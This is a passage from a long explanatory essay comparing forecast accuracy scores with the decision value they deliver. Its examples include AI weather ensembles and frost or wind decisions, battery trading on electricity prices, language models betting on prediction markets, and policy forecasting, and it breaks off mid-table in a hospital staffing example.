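Raeth and Ludwig, however, calculated the gap for each forecast before averaging, because good and bad forecasts could otherwise cancel out. The drawback is that even a perfectly calibrated forecast has a positive gap. The grower's gap is 2 on the coldest and warmest nights and 0 on the others, for an average of 1.6.

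Averaging in this way can reward overconfidence. Suppose the chance of a killing frost is 80% and the crop is otherwise safe. With an honest forecast, the grower protects the crop, expects a cost of 0.8, and has an average gap of 1.28. If the forecaster says 100% instead, the grower still protects and the observed cost is the same, but the expected cost falls to 0 and the average gap to 0.8. Observed cost is a proper score, so it doesn't reward overconfidence and is the better guide to which model served its users well.

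### Similar scores, different costs

The table gives the AI model's results relative to the physics-based ensemble. The percentages are the largest differences across the settings tested.

| Decision | Days ahead | CRPS | Average cost gap | Observed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, low θ (hardy crops) | 15 | similar | up to 19% smaller | up to 15% lower |
| Frost, high θ (sensitive crops) | 15 | similar | up to 15% larger | up to 11% higher |
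| Heat, high θ | 10 | similar | up to 18% smaller | up to 9% lower |
| Wind power | 1 | slightly worse | small differences | slightly lower |

A grower of hardy crops would therefore have done better with the AI model, and a grower of sensitive crops with the physics-based one, but neither could have used the CRPS to choose the better model.

Raeth and Ludwig found no consistent warm or cold bias at the lead times with the largest differences, so the differences probably don't come from a bias that happens to suit users who fear one kind of error more than the other. The differences also persisted when both errors were equally costly, so the AI model probably predicted severe cold better and mild frost worse. The AI ensemble was somewhat overconfident, which may have made its cost gaps look smaller, but the observed costs support the same conclusion.

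For heat, θ, the temperature at which harm is greatest, ranged from 30 °C to 38 °C. The AI model's advantage was larger in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. With θ at 36 °C, many places in central Europe never got hot enough for either model's forecasts to trigger protection, so the choice of model made no difference there.

In the wind task, the owner of an offshore wind farm promises to deliver between 10% and 100% of its capacity, in steps of 10 points, or switches the turbines off. A larger promise earns more, but the owner has to buy expensive power to cover any shortfall. The owner's costs were similar with the AI model and the physics-based ensemble at every lead time. Owners mostly sell their power a day ahead, and at that lead time the AI model led to slightly lower costs despite its slightly worse CRPS. The physics-based ensemble seems to have overestimated the wind a little,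 which leads owners to promise too much.

Raeth and Ludwig suspect that the wind results stayed closer to the general score because this task uses the whole range of outcomes. A frost decision depends on a few degrees around the crop's limit. If one model is better at telling 15 °C from 20 °C, its CRPS improves but the grower gains nothing. A wind farm has no such fixed limit. If each promised unit earns 1 and each missing unit costs 4, the owner should raise the promise until the chance of falling short reaches 25%. That point might be 20% of capacity on a calm day and 90% on a windy one, so over a year the owner pays for errors at many wind speeds. The CRPS averages over a similarly wide range.

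### How far the result reaches

The costs in all three tasks are invented. Raeth and Ludwig looked for existing cost functions for weather decisions and found none, perhaps because companies and governments keep them private. Their simulated growers may also differ from real ones. Protection is worthwhile in this task once the expected damage exceeds a share 1 − *r* of the crop, which makes the cost–loss ratio 1 − *r*. The study charts costs across lead times for growers with *r* = 0.6, a ratio of 0.4. The orchards on Richardson's list had ratios of 0.02 to 0.05, equivalent to an *r* of 0.95 to 0.98.

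The percentages also leave out the cost of protection that proved necessary, which a grower pays whichever model they use. A 15% saving on the costs in the table is therefore less than 15% of the total once that cost is included.

The largest differences came 10 to 15 days ahead, when forecasts have lost much of their skill. A grower decides whether to light heaters much closer to the event. The study didn't include a user who knows only the base rate, so the model with the lower costs at 15 days may have been little better than no forecast.

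The European ensemble's forecasts were scored against the European Centre's operational analysis, its best estimate of current conditions, while the AI model's were scored against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which it had trained. Using different records is common practice, but if one has more frosts near a crop's limit than the other, costs will differ even when the forecasts are equally good. The comparison also used grid boxes about 170 km from north to south. The AI model provides no finer detail than that, but the European ensemble does, and the comparison leaves out this extra detail, which a grower in a frosty valley might need.

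All of these users also followed the forecasts perfectly. The study is good evidence that two models with the same general score can suit different users, but it doesn't show which one a particular grower should use.

### Value curves for AI ensembles

Earlier comparisons of AI and physics-based ensembles used relative economic value, the share of a perfect forecast's savings that a user gets from the actual forecast. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared Google DeepMind's AI ensemble, also called GenCast, with the European ensemble for 2019. GenCast was significantly more accurate, as measured by CRPS, on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. It also had higher relative economic value, so accuracy and value favored the same model in this comparison.

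The size of GenCast's advantage depended on the decision. For extreme heat that occurs about once in seven years, its one-day forecasts had 1.9 times the value of the European ensemble's for a user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.05. For tropical cyclones and a cost–loss ratio of 0.01, GenCast's value was 11% higher one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five. These relative figures need some care, because a forecast with twice a very small value still has little value.

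Price and colleagues chose thresholds in hindsight, so real users would probably have got less value from both ensembles than the curves show. This is unlikely to explain GenCast's lead, though, because GenCast was already at least as well calibrated as the European ensemble and had less to gain from thresholds that correct for poor calibration.

The same method has more serious problems in a study of rainfall over the next few hours. In *MW-Nowcast*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a Microsoft model that predicts rain from radar images. For rain heavier than 16 or 32 mm an hour in the United States, the model's forecasts four and six hours ahead had positive value over a broad range of cost–loss ratios, while those of three rival methods had almost none. One of the three, which mainly extrapolates the movement of existing rain, had a better CRPS than a rival AI ensemble, but its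 forecasts still had little value for people preparing for heavy rain. Wang and colleagues explain that the CRPS gives every location equal weight, so a cautious forecast can score well while missing the most intense rain.

The lead over the rivals is large, but the values are hard to apply to everyday use. The ensembles had only four members, so the lowest nonzero probability was 25%, which is far too coarse for a user who should act when the probability reaches 1%. The test cases were also selected for severe storms. Heavy rain is much rarer on ordinary days, which moves the peak of the value curve toward lower cost–loss ratios and creates many more chances for false alarms.

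*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) set its decision rule without hindsight. Users acted whenever the share of ensemble members predicting the event was at least C/L, with no correction afterwards. The team turned Aardvark Weather, an AI model that produces a single forecast directly from raw observations, into a 49-member ensemble by adding random variation at two stages. They tested both versions on 2018 weather, counting values in the highest or lowest tenth for each location as events.

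One day ahead, the single forecast had value only for users with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56. The ensemble extended this range to between 0.01 and 0.89. At weather stations, the forecasts of unusually warm or cold temperatures had these peak values:

| | Single forecast | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day ahead | 0.47 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| 10 days ahead | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.27 |

Not every user gained from the ensemble. From day seven, its value for temperature shifted toward users with low ratios, while the single forecast kept a small value for unusually warm days at ratios above about 0.3. For strong winds at the stations, the ensemble's peak value on day one was 0.34, compared with 0.23 for the single forecast, and neither had any value from day seven.

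At about 30 Pacific stations, the ensemble's temperature forecasts two to four days ahead had errors up to 13% larger than the single forecast's, yet they were more valuable. Much of this conflict arises because the accuracy measure scored the average of the ensemble members, which discards the probabilities that users act on. Scoring the probabilities might have produced the same ranking as the value curves.

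The single forecast is also easy to beat, since it can only give a yes or no. Almeida and colleagues compared their ensemble with the European one on CRPS but not on value. Their ensemble's CRPS was 71% worse one day ahead and 9% to 17% worse after ten days. These results give someone who already receives the European ensemble no reason to switch.

### Forecasting what users act on

A model can also lose value by forecasting the wrong quantity. Frost damage depends on the coldest moment of the night, but many AI models produce temperatures only every six or twelve hours. Even if those temperatures are exactly right, the lowest will often be warmer than the true minimum. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues therefore trained GEM-2, a model from the forecasting company Salient, to predict daily highs and lows directly (*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and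 Decision-Centric Variables*, 2026).

GEM-2 was more valuable than the European ensemble for most variables. Whether it was more valuable than FGN, the successor to GenCast, depended on the user. GEM-2 was best for short-range temperature and, at most lead times, for daily highs. FGN was better at 7 and 14 days, especially for wind, rain and the height of a mid-atmosphere pressure surface. For those three variables, all the models had little value for users with ratios below 0.01.

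GEM-2's lead on daily highs may come partly from how the models were tested. The other AI models don't produce daily highs, so Rauba and colleagues estimated them from average temperatures and the usual difference between day and night. They acknowledge that this may understate how well those models could predict extremes. It is also unclear how they chose the decision threshold. They describe it as the cost–loss ratio, but also say that they followed GenCast's calculation, which picks the best threshold in hindsight.

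Some tools report a dollar value without scoring any decisions. An online demonstration by NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, lets people enter the costs of a power company or a rocket launch and see what each weather model would save them. It calculates a quality factor from each model's typical error:

Q = 1 − (model's error / baseline model's error)

The tool assumes that the user captures a fraction Q, between 0 and 1, of the greatest possible saving. For a single variable and lead time, a less accurate model can therefore never show a larger saving than a more accurate one. NCAR warns that the figures come from error ratios, not from counts of hits, misses and false alarms.

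### Electricity markets put a price on errors

In electricity, real prices can replace some of the invented costs. Hot weather raises demand for air conditioning, and a grid operator who underestimates it has to find more power at short notice. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) reports that traders on Kalshi, a betting exchange, predicted the next day's high in seven US cities with 10% less error than the best public forecast. Around Chicago, each degree above 75 °F adds about 340 to 480 megawatts to the evening peak in demand. The traders' advantage of a third of a degree would cut the error in predicted demand by more than 100 megawatts, which the paper values at "arguably tens of thousands of dollars" per summer day. That figure is a rough conversion and does not come from an operator's recorded savings.

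Researchers can calculate profits more directly for buying electricity when it is cheap, storing it in a battery, and selling it when it is expensive. Studies of this kind use forecasts of electricity prices instead of weather. Researchers usually simulate the battery, but they use actual market prices, so they don't have to make assumptions about the losses.

In two studies of electricity markets, more accurate forecasts came with higher profits. *From electricity prices to profits* (2026) found that more accurate forecasts of German and Spanish prices led to higher profits and smaller losses on bad days. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026) also found higher profits with better forecasts, in markets where traders buy and sell on the day of delivery. The link was stronger for more aggressive trading strategies, which are more sensitive to forecast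 errors.

*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) found that, of the AI models compared, TabPFN-3 had the best CRPS in all three markets, but a related model, TabPFN-TS-3, earned more with every version of the trading strategy. The models' ranking by profit also varied more between markets than their ranking by accuracy.

The trading strategy itself may be responsible. In this popular strategy, the trader picks the hours with the lowest and highest predicted prices, then sets a maximum buying price and a minimum selling price based on how uncertain the forecast is. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) shows that the strategy can reward forecasters who exaggerate their uncertainty.

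Suppose the price in the cheap hour is equally likely to be anywhere from €30 to €50, and the price in the expensive hour anywhere from €70 to €90, independently of the first. The trader sets the most they will pay at a level that the market price has a 75% chance of being at or below, according to the forecast. They set the least they will accept at a level that the market price has a 75% chance of reaching or exceeding. The battery loses no energy, and trades only if both orders succeed.

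| | Honest forecast | Forecast with twice the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Highest buying price | €45 | €50 |
| Lowest selling price | €75 | €70 |
| Chance that both orders succeed | 56% | 100% |
| Average profit per completed trade | €45 | €40 |
| Average profit per day | €25.31 | €40 |

Exaggerating the uncertainty raises the average profit by 58%, because the honest forecast makes the trader turn down profitable trades. The trader could earn the same €40 with the honest forecast by relaxing the price limits. When a less accurate model wins under a rule like this, it may only be compensating for a bad rule. The cost–loss model avoids this problem because acting when the probability exceeds C/L is the best response to an honest probability.

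Hirsch and Ziel also examined batteries that make the best possible use of the whole forecast. Exaggerated forecasts then have no advantage on average, but profit can still be a poor way to tell good forecasts from bad ones. If a forecast puts every hour's price €20 too high, a battery that trades without price limits will choose the same hours and earn the same profit as it would with a perfect forecast. But a factory that uses the same forecast to decide whether tomorrow's electricity will be cheap enough to run its machines could lose money.

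## Do more accurate language-model forecasters make more profitable bets?

Battery studies use real electricity prices, but the profit still depends on the battery's trading rule. On a prediction market, the decision follows more directly from the forecast. Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket let people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance and buys the contract for 50 cents expects to make 10 cents.

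Trading the contract is a cost–loss decision in which every trader has the same threshold, the price *q*. The contract costs *q* whatever happens and pays $1 with probability *p*, so a trader should buy it when *p* is greater than *q*. When *p* is less than *q*, the trader should buy the opposite contract, which costs 1 − *q* and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen.

For language models, betting profit is easier to observe than the value of any other kind of decision. The exchange publishes the price and settles the contract, so researchers don't have to invent costs the way Raeth and Ludwig did for their frost decisions. They can also collect results on thousands of questions within months.

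Betting simulations need forecasts that the model made without knowing the outcome. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model today who would win the 2022 World Cup. The model names Argentina with near certainty because its training data includes reports of the tournament. A simulated bet on Argentina would make a profit because the model remembered the result.

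### Further from the truth, on the right side of the price

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from Kalshi before anyone knows the answers. Every model gets the same news reports and current prices, then gives a probability for each contract. The benchmark then simulates a $1 bet on whichever side is cheaper relative to the model's forecast.

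A more accurate forecast can lose money when a less accurate one makes it. In an example from the paper, an event's true chance is 60% and the price is 50 cents. One model forecasts 45% and another forecasts 90%. The first is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33. But 45% is below the price, so a trader who follows it buys "no" contracts, which pay off only 40% of the time, and loses an average of 10 cents on each. Following the 90% forecast means buying "yes" contracts, which make an average of 10 cents each. The price itself, with an expected score of 0.25, is more accurate than either model.

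The rankings by Brier score and by return also differed in the benchmark's results, which cover 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025. GPT-5 had the best Brier score, 0.184, just ahead of the market price at 0.187, and its bets returned 94 cents per dollar. Claude Opus 4.1 was tenth on the Brier score but had the highest return, 98 cents. Grok-4 was sixth on the Brier score and returned 86 cents, one of the lowest returns.

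None of the 23 models and variants broke even. Their ranking by return is very uncertain, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.1 was 9 cents either way. Repeating the market price as a forecast returned 90 cents, so part of the models' losses probably came from the cost of trading rather than their forecasts. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Where the profit comes from

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out how accuracy and profit are related. If traders size their bets by a rule matched to the scoring rule, then

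profit = score advantage over the market + distance from the market price − trading losses

For the Brier score, the matching rule is to bet in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. Gu and colleagues add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the usual Brier score. On a yes-or-no event, their rule then amounts to buying 4(*p* − *q*) "yes" contracts, or "no" contracts if that number is negative. With *o* as the outcome, 1 or 0, and no trading losses, the equation is

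4(*p* − *q*)(*o* − *q*) = 2[(*q* − *o*)² − (*p* − *o*)²] + 2(*p* − *q*)²

The left side is the number of contracts multiplied by the profit on each. The first term on the right is how much better the forecast scored than the price, and the second is how far apart the forecast and price were. Multiplying out both sides shows that they are equal whatever the outcome.

The table applies the equation to the event with a true chance of 60% and a price of 50 cents, and adds a forecaster who knows the true chance.

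| Forecast | Bet | Score advantage | Distance | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2 "no" contracts | −0.025 | 0.005 | −$0.02 |
| 60% | 0.4 "yes" contracts | 0.02 | 0.02 | $0.04 |
| 90% | 1.6 "yes" contracts | −0.16 | 0.32 | $0.16 |

The 90% forecast scores 0.16 worse than the market, but its distance from the price adds 0.32, so it makes a profit of 0.16, four times what the perfect forecaster makes. Both traders make 20 cents per dollar spent, so the whole difference comes from the size of the bet.

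This result can reverse when a large order uses up the cheapest contracts on offer, because the later ones cost more. If buying 1.6 contracts pushed the price steadily from 50 to 90 cents, the trader would pay an average of 70 cents for contracts worth 60 and lose $0.16, which equals the score disadvantage.

Some markets always work this way because they use an automated market maker, a program that sells to anyone and adjusts its price after every trade. If a trader keeps buying until the price equals their forecast, their trading losses exactly cancel the distance term, so they can expect a profit only if they are more accurate than the market. Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers instead, and there an overconfident forecaster can profit from being on the right side of the price.

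### An accuracy advantage is easy to waste

The equation guarantees that any forecaster who is more accurate than the market will profit on average, as long as the distance term covers the trading losses. But this guarantee depends on how much the trader bets on each question.

Suppose ten contracts each cost 50 cents. A forecaster estimates a 55% chance on nine of them when the true chance is 45%, and correctly estimates 90% on the tenth. The forecaster has a better average Brier score than the market because its tenth forecast is much closer to the true chance than the price is. Yet a trader who buys one of each contract can expect to lose 45 cents in total on the nine and make 40 cents on the tenth, a net loss of 5 cents. A trader who instead buys one contract for every 10 points of disagreement between the forecast and the price can expect to lose about 23 cents on the nine and make $1.60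 on the tenth.

Gu and colleagues prove that matching bets to the scoring rule is essentially the only strategy that guarantees an expected profit whenever the forecast beats the market. They also tested the strategy on 94,453 forecasts from 18 versions of 14 language models, using past prices from Kalshi and Polymarket. Some of the results are below, with the score advantage and distance shown as percentages of the money spent, so together they give the return, apart from rounding.

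| Model | Score advantage | Distance | Return | Return with equal bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (version B) | +11.7 | 27.2 | 38.9% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | 16.7 | 29.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | 15.9 | 26.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (version B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.5+ (version B) | −58.4 | 64.0 | 5.6% | −2.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | −37.5 | 32.0 | −5.5% | −0.9% |

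Accuracy did matter, as the five of the 18 versions that scored better than the market also had the five highest returns, all above 25%. Their average advantage was less than 0.01 on the scoring scale, which would look negligible on a leaderboard, but it could still produce large returns because the betting rule put most of the money where the model's forecast differed most from the market's.

Among the 13 versions that scored worse than the market, accuracy was a poor predictor of profit. Qwen 3.5+ had the worst score of all 18 versions relative to the market, yet it made a small profit. The GPT-5.5 version in the table was the only one of the 13 whose profit was statistically distinguishable from zero. Its plausible returns range from 2% to 33%, and one such result among 13 versions could be luck.

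Much of the advantage disappeared under other common betting rules. Betting only on the largest disagreement within each event turned the profits of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol into losses of 19% and 13%. Betting more on smaller disagreements, on the theory that large ones are probably mistakes, lost money with all three leading models in the table.

The Kelly criterion did worst for most models. Under this rule, traders bet the share of their wealth that would make it grow fastest if the forecast were exactly right. For a 90% forecast and a price of 50 cents, that share is 80%. If the true chance is 60%, a trader can expect to win three of every five such bets, and would have 23% of their money left after those five. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 lost everything under this rule. GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money more than tenfold, but the margin of error is too wide for that figure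 to mean much.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also found that better rules for choosing and sizing bets improved trading results when the forecasts stayed the same, although its sample was modest.

Gu and colleagues simulated these profits using prices at which a trader could have bought, but they assumed that buying would never move those prices. In thin markets, where few contracts are on offer, this assumption favors models that make large bets.

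### Twenty-six days with $200

To test the method in real trading, Gu and colleagues gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to bet on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the agent updated its forecasts and bought or sold contracts to match. It completed 236 orders in 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and finished with $360.67, a return of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls to 24%, so much of the profit depended on a few trades.

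Gu and colleagues also describe a live bet that a Gemini 3 agent made in late March on whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would hold more than 415 million barrels on April 1. The government had announced a large release of oil, so most traders expected the figure to fall. The agent worked out that the next official count had a Friday morning cutoff, too early to reflect the release. It bought "yes" contracts at 12 cents and sold them the next day at 87 cents.

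The trial shows that the method can make money after fees on a very small scale, but someone betting $200,000 would quickly have run out of cheap contracts. The trial can't show how the method would do in a typical month, and Gu and colleagues say they didn't intend it to establish a reliable trading advantage. Nicole Kagan, one of the paper's five authors, works for Kalshi's research arm, and Kalshi benefits if people believe that skilled forecasters can profit on its exchange. Her affiliation matters more for the trading results than for the equation, which readers can check by hand.

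### Right more often, and poorer

Some forecasters lose money because their measure of accuracy doesn't account for the cost of each mistake. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. Training made the model's predictions more accurate, but the trained model earned less in simulated trading than the untrained version.

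Jang and colleagues blame the training reward, which gave one point for a correct label and none for a wrong one, regardless of how far the price moved. For example, a trader who is right on seven days when the price moves 1% and wrong on three days when it moves 5% is right 70% of the time but loses about 8%.

In a 2026 study of 222 million trades, Joshua Della Vedova found a similar pattern among users of a large prediction market. According to Quantpedia's summary, *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. The automated traders got better prices and bought earlier, on average more than eight days before the outcome, compared with about three for casual traders.

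The share of winning picks is a poor measure of forecasting skill. If prices are well calibrated, anyone can be right 85% of the time by buying contracts at 85 cents, but they will make no profit. Della Vedova found that no group of traders picked winners more often than the prices implied. His results therefore don't contradict the equation, which predicts a profit only for those who forecast better than the price. But they do show that people can profit without forecasting better, by buying at slightly better prices than everyone else. The label "automated" is approximate. LeCompte, in *Prediction Versus Execution*, reports that it covers any account with more than 50 trades a day or 1,000 in total, which may include people who trade often by hand.

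Profit is an even weaker sign of skill in stock trading, because almost everyone who owns shares gains when the market rises. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested language models as traders and found that none had a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market doesn't explain. A simple rule that followed price trends made more than any of the models.

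### How far does profit stand for value?

A trader's profit depends on other people's mistakes. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the busiest 0.2% of users in Kalshi's election markets accounted for 79% of the money traded and made a return of 1.5%. Every other group lost money on average, and people who made only one trade lost 56%. If the losing traders stopped betting, or more good forecasters joined, the same forecasts would earn less but would be just as useful to a business planning for the election result.

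A trader's profit also doesn't measure how much a bet helps other people. Macey and Enriques (2026) argue that prediction markets benefit society mainly through the information in their prices. A trader who moves a wrong price toward the truth helps everyone who relies on that price. The agent earned $45.65 on the petroleum bet by noticing when officials count barrels. Anyone managing the oil supply would already have known that the release was coming, and it made little difference to them which weekly report it appeared in.

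Some betting profits don't come from forecasting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* describes a member of the US armed forces who made more than $400,000 on Polymarket using classified information about the planned capture of Venezuela's president. French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport temperature sensor to win bets on the weather.

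A forecast can also be valuable without earning a trader anything. Suppose a health ministry can spend $20 million to prevent an outbreak that would cost $100 million, so prevention is worthwhile if the chance of an outbreak is above 20%. Outbreaks like this happen in 5% of years, so a ministry that knew only the base rate would do nothing. If a market price and a language model's forecast both correctly imply a 60% chance, a trader has no reason to bet on the forecast, but a ministry that acted on it would save a net $40 million on average.

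The ministry could have saved just as much by looking up the market price. A model that only matches the market is therefore most useful on questions that nobody is betting on. Most questions a ministry faces are of this kind. Prophet Arena can't show how well models would do on those questions, because its models see the market price before they answer.

A profitable forecast can also leave the ministry's decision unchanged. If the price is 85 cents and a model correctly estimates a 95% probability, a trader makes 10 cents per contract on average, but the ministry should act whether the probability is 85% or 95%.

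### Valuing forecasts for policy

Governments also have to decide which questions are worth forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their view of a larger issue.

Suppose an official puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and can ask one of two questions, each equally likely to be answered yes or no. A yes to the first would raise the official's estimate to 18%, and a no would lower it to 2%. The second would move the estimate only to 11% or 9%. If each question is scored by the average squared change in the estimate, the first scores 0.0064 and the second 0.0001, so the first is 64 times as informative.

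How much money that information saves depends on the decision. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 billion and protection costs $50 million, which makes the threshold 5%. Without an answer, the official would pay for protection. After a no to the first question, they could skip it and accept an average loss of $20 million. Across both possible answers, the average expense falls from $50 million to $35 million, so the answer is worth $15 million. If protection cost $300 million, the threshold would be 30%, and neither question could change the decision. The first would still be 64 times as informative, but both would be worth nothing to this official. Scores of this kind are good for finding questions that could matter, but choosing among them for a particular decision also requires knowing its threshold.

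Many policy choices depend on a program's likely effects, which prediction markets rarely cover. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked language models to predict the effects found in economics studies, most of them randomized experiments, from the plans that economists had registered. The models had no web access, and their training data ended before the results came out.

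Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ on the outcome. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers, and half of its predictions were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models' ranges contained the result about as often as they should, and were wider for effects that proved harder to predict.

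These results are good evidence that language models can predict the effects of economic programs better than two simple rules, but the rules are easy to beat. An official who knows about schools wouldn't expect a tutoring program to have the average effect of a set of unrelated studies. Vivalt argues that where no experiment exists, AI forecasts need only improve on human ones, but the comparisons with simple rules don't test whether they do. The forecasts also had much larger errors for a few papers than for the rest, so accuracy on a new program could be well below average.

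Small errors don't guarantee good funding decisions either. Suppose a tutoring program is worth its cost if it raises test scores by at least 0.10 standard deviations. If a model predicts 0.12 and the true effect is 0.07, the error is 0.05, about Vivalt's median, but a ministry that trusts the forecast will fund a program it should have rejected. If the model predicts 0.40 and the true effect is 0.20, the error is four times as large, but the ministry is still right to fund the program.

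Researchers could test for this with the same forecasts. They would use program costs to set a range of plausible thresholds, then compare the regret of a ministry that followed the model with the regret of one that followed its own experts.

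## Which dependencies does a decision-based score bring to light?

An analyst can calculate an accuracy score from forecasts and outcomes alone, but to score a decision, they also have to write down everything its payoff depends on. This can reveal an unmodeled dependency, which is something that affects the payoff but is missing from the forecast or its score. It is often a link between events that forecasters predict separately.

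### Two sites and one backup

Suppose a company runs two sites, each of which loses power in 10% of weeks. It owns one backup generator, which can serve either site. If both lose power in the same week, the company loses 100. Renting a second generator for 3 a week would prevent that loss.

A forecaster gives each of two sites a 10% chance of failure every week. The same storms tend to hit both sites, but the manager assumes the failures are independent and multiplies the two probabilities to get a 1% chance of a double failure. The expected loss is then only 1 a week, so the manager doesn't rent.

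| | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Both sites fail | 1% | 8% |
| Only the first fails | 9% | 2% |
| Only the second fails | 9% | 2% |
| Neither fails | 81% | 88% |
| Average weekly cost without a second generator | 1 | 8 |
| Average weekly cost with one | 3 | 3 |

Going without the second generator costs 8 a week on average. The regret is 5 compared with always renting, and the cost gap is 7 because the manager expected an average cost of 1.

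Each site fails in 10% of weeks in both columns, so each site's forecast is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.09 whether or not the failures coincide. Valuing the forecasts one site at a time would not reveal the problem either. If each site had its own manager, who rented a generator for that site alone, each manager would need to know only the 10% and would on average pay what they expected. The dependency shows up only in the company's total costs, because the loss of 100 depends on what happens at both sites.

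An accuracy score can also reveal the dependency if someone scores the right event, which here is a double failure. For that event, a constant forecast of 1% has a Brier score of 0.0785, and a constant forecast of 8% has a better one, 0.0736. A company with 20 sites has 190 pairs of sites and more than a million possible combinations of failures, which is too many for a forecaster to check. The analyst can use the decision to identify which event to score.

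### Tracing a cost gap

A persistent cost gap can have more than one cause. The gap would also be 7 if double failures were as rare as the manager assumed but cost 800 each. The manager has to count the double failures to find out which explanation is right. In 100 weeks there should be about eight. If the sites were independent, the chance of seeing that many would be less than one in 100,000. After only 12 weeks, though, there is a 37% chance that no double failure has happened yet, in which case the manager's decision still looks fine.

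Better forecasts for each site can make the dependency harmless. Suppose one week in ten is stormy, and in a stormy week each site has a 90% chance of failing, regardless of what happens at the other. A forecaster who can recognize stormy weeks will say 90% for each site, and multiplying those forecasts gives the correct chance that both fail, 81%. The manager can then rent the second generator only in stormy weeks, at an average cost of about 0.3 a week instead of 3.

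Relative economic value has no equivalent of the cost gap, as Raeth and Ludwig point out. It would reflect the company's losses but not show that the manager had expected them to be much smaller.

A smaller gap between expected and actual costs doesn't always mean better decisions, however. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) describes an AI model trained partly on the costs of frost protection. This training narrowed the gap, but total cost barely changed. The paper's explanation is that frost was common in the data, so ordinary training already gave enough weight to temperatures near freezing. The gap narrowed in cases without frost but widened slightly when frost occurred.

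### Weather in several places at once

Grid operators face the two-site problem on a larger scale. The reserve power they need depends on the combined output of many wind farms, and the storage they need depends on how long calm weather lasts. Suppose a battery can carry a town through one calm evening but not two in a row, and 20% of evenings are calm. If evenings were independent, both evenings would be calm in 4% of consecutive pairs. If a calm evening is followed by another 60% of the time, the figure is 12%. An operator who assumes independence would then underestimate the risk of running out by a factor of three, even if each evening's forecast is calibrated.

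Weather ensembles can represent these links because each member is a complete picture of the weather across a region. Suppose 5 of 50 members predict a failure at the first site, 5 predict one at the second, and 4 predict both. Counting members gives an 8% chance of a double failure. A manager who receives only the two separate probabilities can't recover that number. An analyst can also lose this information by correcting each site's forecasts separately and then pairing them in the wrong order. The mismatch wouldn't change either site's Brier score or CRPS, because neither score depends on which member produced which value.

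The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and *y* is what happened, then

Energy score = E‖X − *y*‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of values. As with the CRPS, lower is better. Writing 1 for a failed site and 0 for a working one, the correct joint forecast for the two sites has an average score of 0.139, and the forecast that assumes independence has 0.144. The energy score therefore prefers the right forecast, but by only 4%. Acting on the wrong forecast costs 8 a week instead of 3, which nobody could have guessed from the scores.

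Assuming independence can also make an operator too cautious. If the wind usually picks up at one farm when it drops at another, the two farms need less reserve than they would if their outputs were independent.

Raeth and Ludwig based each simulated wind power decision on the forecast for a single grid point, so their results can't show whether the AI model or the European ensemble is better for an operator who holds reserve for many wind farms. One ensemble could be much better at predicting when the wind will drop across a whole region, and the simulated costs would not reflect it. To test this, researchers would have to add up the output of all the farms within each ensemble member before choosing how much reserve to hold.

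### Patients who need the same staff

The ordinary net benefit formula adds up results patient by patient, as if treating one patient never took time or a bed that another needed. *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when staff time is limited. Its model estimated which patients admitted to Stanford Hospital would die within a year, so that doctors could talk with them about the care they wanted. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 against the judgments of an experienced nurse, who reviewed patients' charts to decide who was suitable for such a conversation.

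The team valued the conversations by their effect on later healthcare spending. It estimated that a conversation saved $8,472 for a suitable patient and wasted $3,324 on an unsuitable one, which implies a decision threshold of 28%. It then simulated 5,000 days at the hospital. At first, every suitable patient the model flagged got a conversation, and then the team applied various limits.

| Limits in the simulation | Share of the best-case benefit |
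|---|---|
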